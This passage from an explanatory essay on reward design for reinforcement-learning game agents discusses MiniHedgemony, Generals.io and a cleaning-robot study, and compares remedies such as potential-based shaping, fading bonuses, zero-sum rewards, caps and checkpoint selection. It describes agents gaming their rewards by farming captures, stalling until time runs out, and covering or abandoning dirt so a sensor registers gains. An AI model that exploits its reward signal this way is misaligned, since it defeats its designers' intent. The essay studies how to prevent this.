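In *MiniHedgemony*, Wang and Soatto tested shaping that was not potential-based. The paper is a student project from a Stanford course, so it carries less weight than the Generals.io papers. They built a 20-turn game, loosely based on a war game by the research organisation RAND, in which an attacker and a defender allocate limited resources. One set of agents trained on the game's own scoring rules. Others trained on the same rules plus either a larger penalty for bad outcomes or a penalty for taking actions, which Wang and Soatto hoped would teach more disciplined strategies.

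Later versions consistently beat earlier ones over about 50 generations under the game's own scoring. When penalties were added, agents became passive and many games ran out of time. Wang and Soatto suggest that the game already rewards caution, so adding the penalties counted it twice.

A penalty for losing can have this effect if, for example, a win earns 1, a loss earns −2 and running out of time earns 0. Two equally strong players who fight to a finish then average (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5 each, so both do better by letting the clock run out. An agent should fight only if it expects to win more than two thirds of the time. Subtracting the opponent's reward, as OpenAI Five did, would remove this effect, because a win would then earn 1 − (−2) = 3 and a loss −2 − 1 = −3.

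The experiment doesn't show whether the agents played passively because the reward was wrong or because training failed. Wang and Soatto had planned to compare styles of play only between agents whose later versions reliably beat earlier ones, and the agents with added penalties never met that standard. Training was fragile in general. One version of the setup collapsed and only partly recovered, until they limited how much each update could change the policy. The penalties would be expected to produce passive play, but the agents may also have stopped learning for other reasons.

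### Remedies between the two positions

For a designer without the hardware to train on a win-only reward, potential-based shaping is usually the best place to start. It gives frequent feedback and leaves the best policy unchanged, but someone has to choose the potential and handle discounting and the end of the game correctly. The choice of potential also matters more in practice than the theorem implies. Straka reports that agents with different weights on land, army and castles played visibly differently, one expanding more and another hoarding its army, although all of them beat the agent without shaping. More feedback isn't always better. In the Gin Rummy study, a dense reward for every move slowed or prevented learning.

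Training from easier starting positions, as in the 2026 Generals.io project, avoids the need for a potential. It requires a simulator that can start a game from any position and a sequence of stages that suits the game. An agent that spends too long on short games may learn to rush, so the last stage has to use the real starting positions.

A designer can fade out the shaping by multiplying the intermediate rewards by a factor β that falls from 1 to 0 during training. The agent gets frequent feedback as a beginner and trains on the win alone by the end. In the capture game, the reward of 0.1 becomes 0.1β. A farmer facing another farmer earns 4β, while a finisher in its place earns 0.4β + 0.8, so farming remains the better reply until β drops below 0.22. If β falls steadily over 40,000 games, that happens at about game 31,000, which leaves only 9,000 games to relearn how to finish. The logged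 return also falls with β, so the engineer has to log wins separately.

**Making the reward zero-sum** takes one line of code and removes any gain that two copies of the agent can make together, including by stalling. As in the capture game, the reward for captures can still outweigh the reward for winning against other opponents, and the average return in mirror matches no longer reveals this.

If the total capture reward is capped at 0.4, with 0.1 for each of the first four captures, the farmer's return against the reference opponent falls from 3.2 to 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, while the finisher still earns 1.0. Replacing wN with 0.4 in the wN/2 limit shows that the highest-return policy's win rate can be at most 20 percentage points below the best possible. A cap of 0.1 would reduce this to 5 points, but the agent would get no reward for captures after the first. The agent's input also needs to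 include the number of captures already rewarded, because otherwise the value of a position would depend on information the agent doesn't have.

A fixed bonus per capture encourages more captures however many the agent already makes. The designer could instead set a constraint and look for the highest win rate among policies that average at least three captures per game. The training program would raise the bonus while the average is below three and lower it toward zero while the average is above three, so an agent that averages four captures would soon be training on the win alone. However, the bonus can swing back and forth during training, which keeps changing the agent's objective, and a badly chosen minimum could rule out the best play.

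A constraint can also forbid an exploit. Osei came close to this by penalizing the cleaning robot 2 points for each violation (covering or abandoning dirt). In that small world, each piece of dirt that stops showing on the sensor has been delivered, covered, or picked up but never delivered, so the sensor's total gain equals deliveries plus violations. If a program ended the episode or blocked the action after K violations, deliveries could fall short of the sensor's gain by at most K.

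Osei tested a fixed penalty rather than such a hard limit. A fixed penalty is just another term in the reward, and its size has to be right. The paper describes the final agent as free of both violations, but its own figures show a sensor gain of 3, two deliveries and one violation. Since the agent covered nothing, it must have picked up one piece of dirt without delivering it. The method also required Osei to know the exploits in advance. In a board game, captures and wins have no such exact relation, so a limit on repeated captures would stop one kind of farming without guaranteeing good play, and it might forbid some strong moves.

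To choose checkpoints by win rate, the engineer saves the agent regularly, tests each version against frozen reference opponents and keeps the one that wins most. In the invented run, that is the agent from game 20,000, with a 70 percent win rate. The method needs no change to training and works whatever caused the decline, but it requires extra test games, including a retest of the chosen version.

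A win-rate test can also control which opponents the agent meets. Straka and Schmid added a new version of the agent to the pool of training opponents only after it had won 45 percent of its games against the current pool. The threshold was below half because those opponents always played their most probable move, while the learner still chose at random. The test keeps weak versions out of the pool, but the reward still determines the learner's updates.

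Averaging the weights of recent versions is an alternative to picking a single checkpoint. The 2026 Generals.io agent used a running average of its network's weights over roughly the last thousand updates. Late in training, the averaged version was still 32 Elo points stronger than the latest weights, or about a 55 percent win rate against them. Averaging smooths out sudden changes and may preserve skills that the newest version has lost. But if a faulty reward pulls every version in the same direction, the average moves that way too.

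Choosing an earlier checkpoint avoids the fall in win rate but doesn't fix the reward. The agent from game 20,000 is only the best player that training produced before farming captures took over. If the engineer resumes training from it with the same reward, it will probably start farming again, and any improvement beyond 70 percent will require changing the reward.
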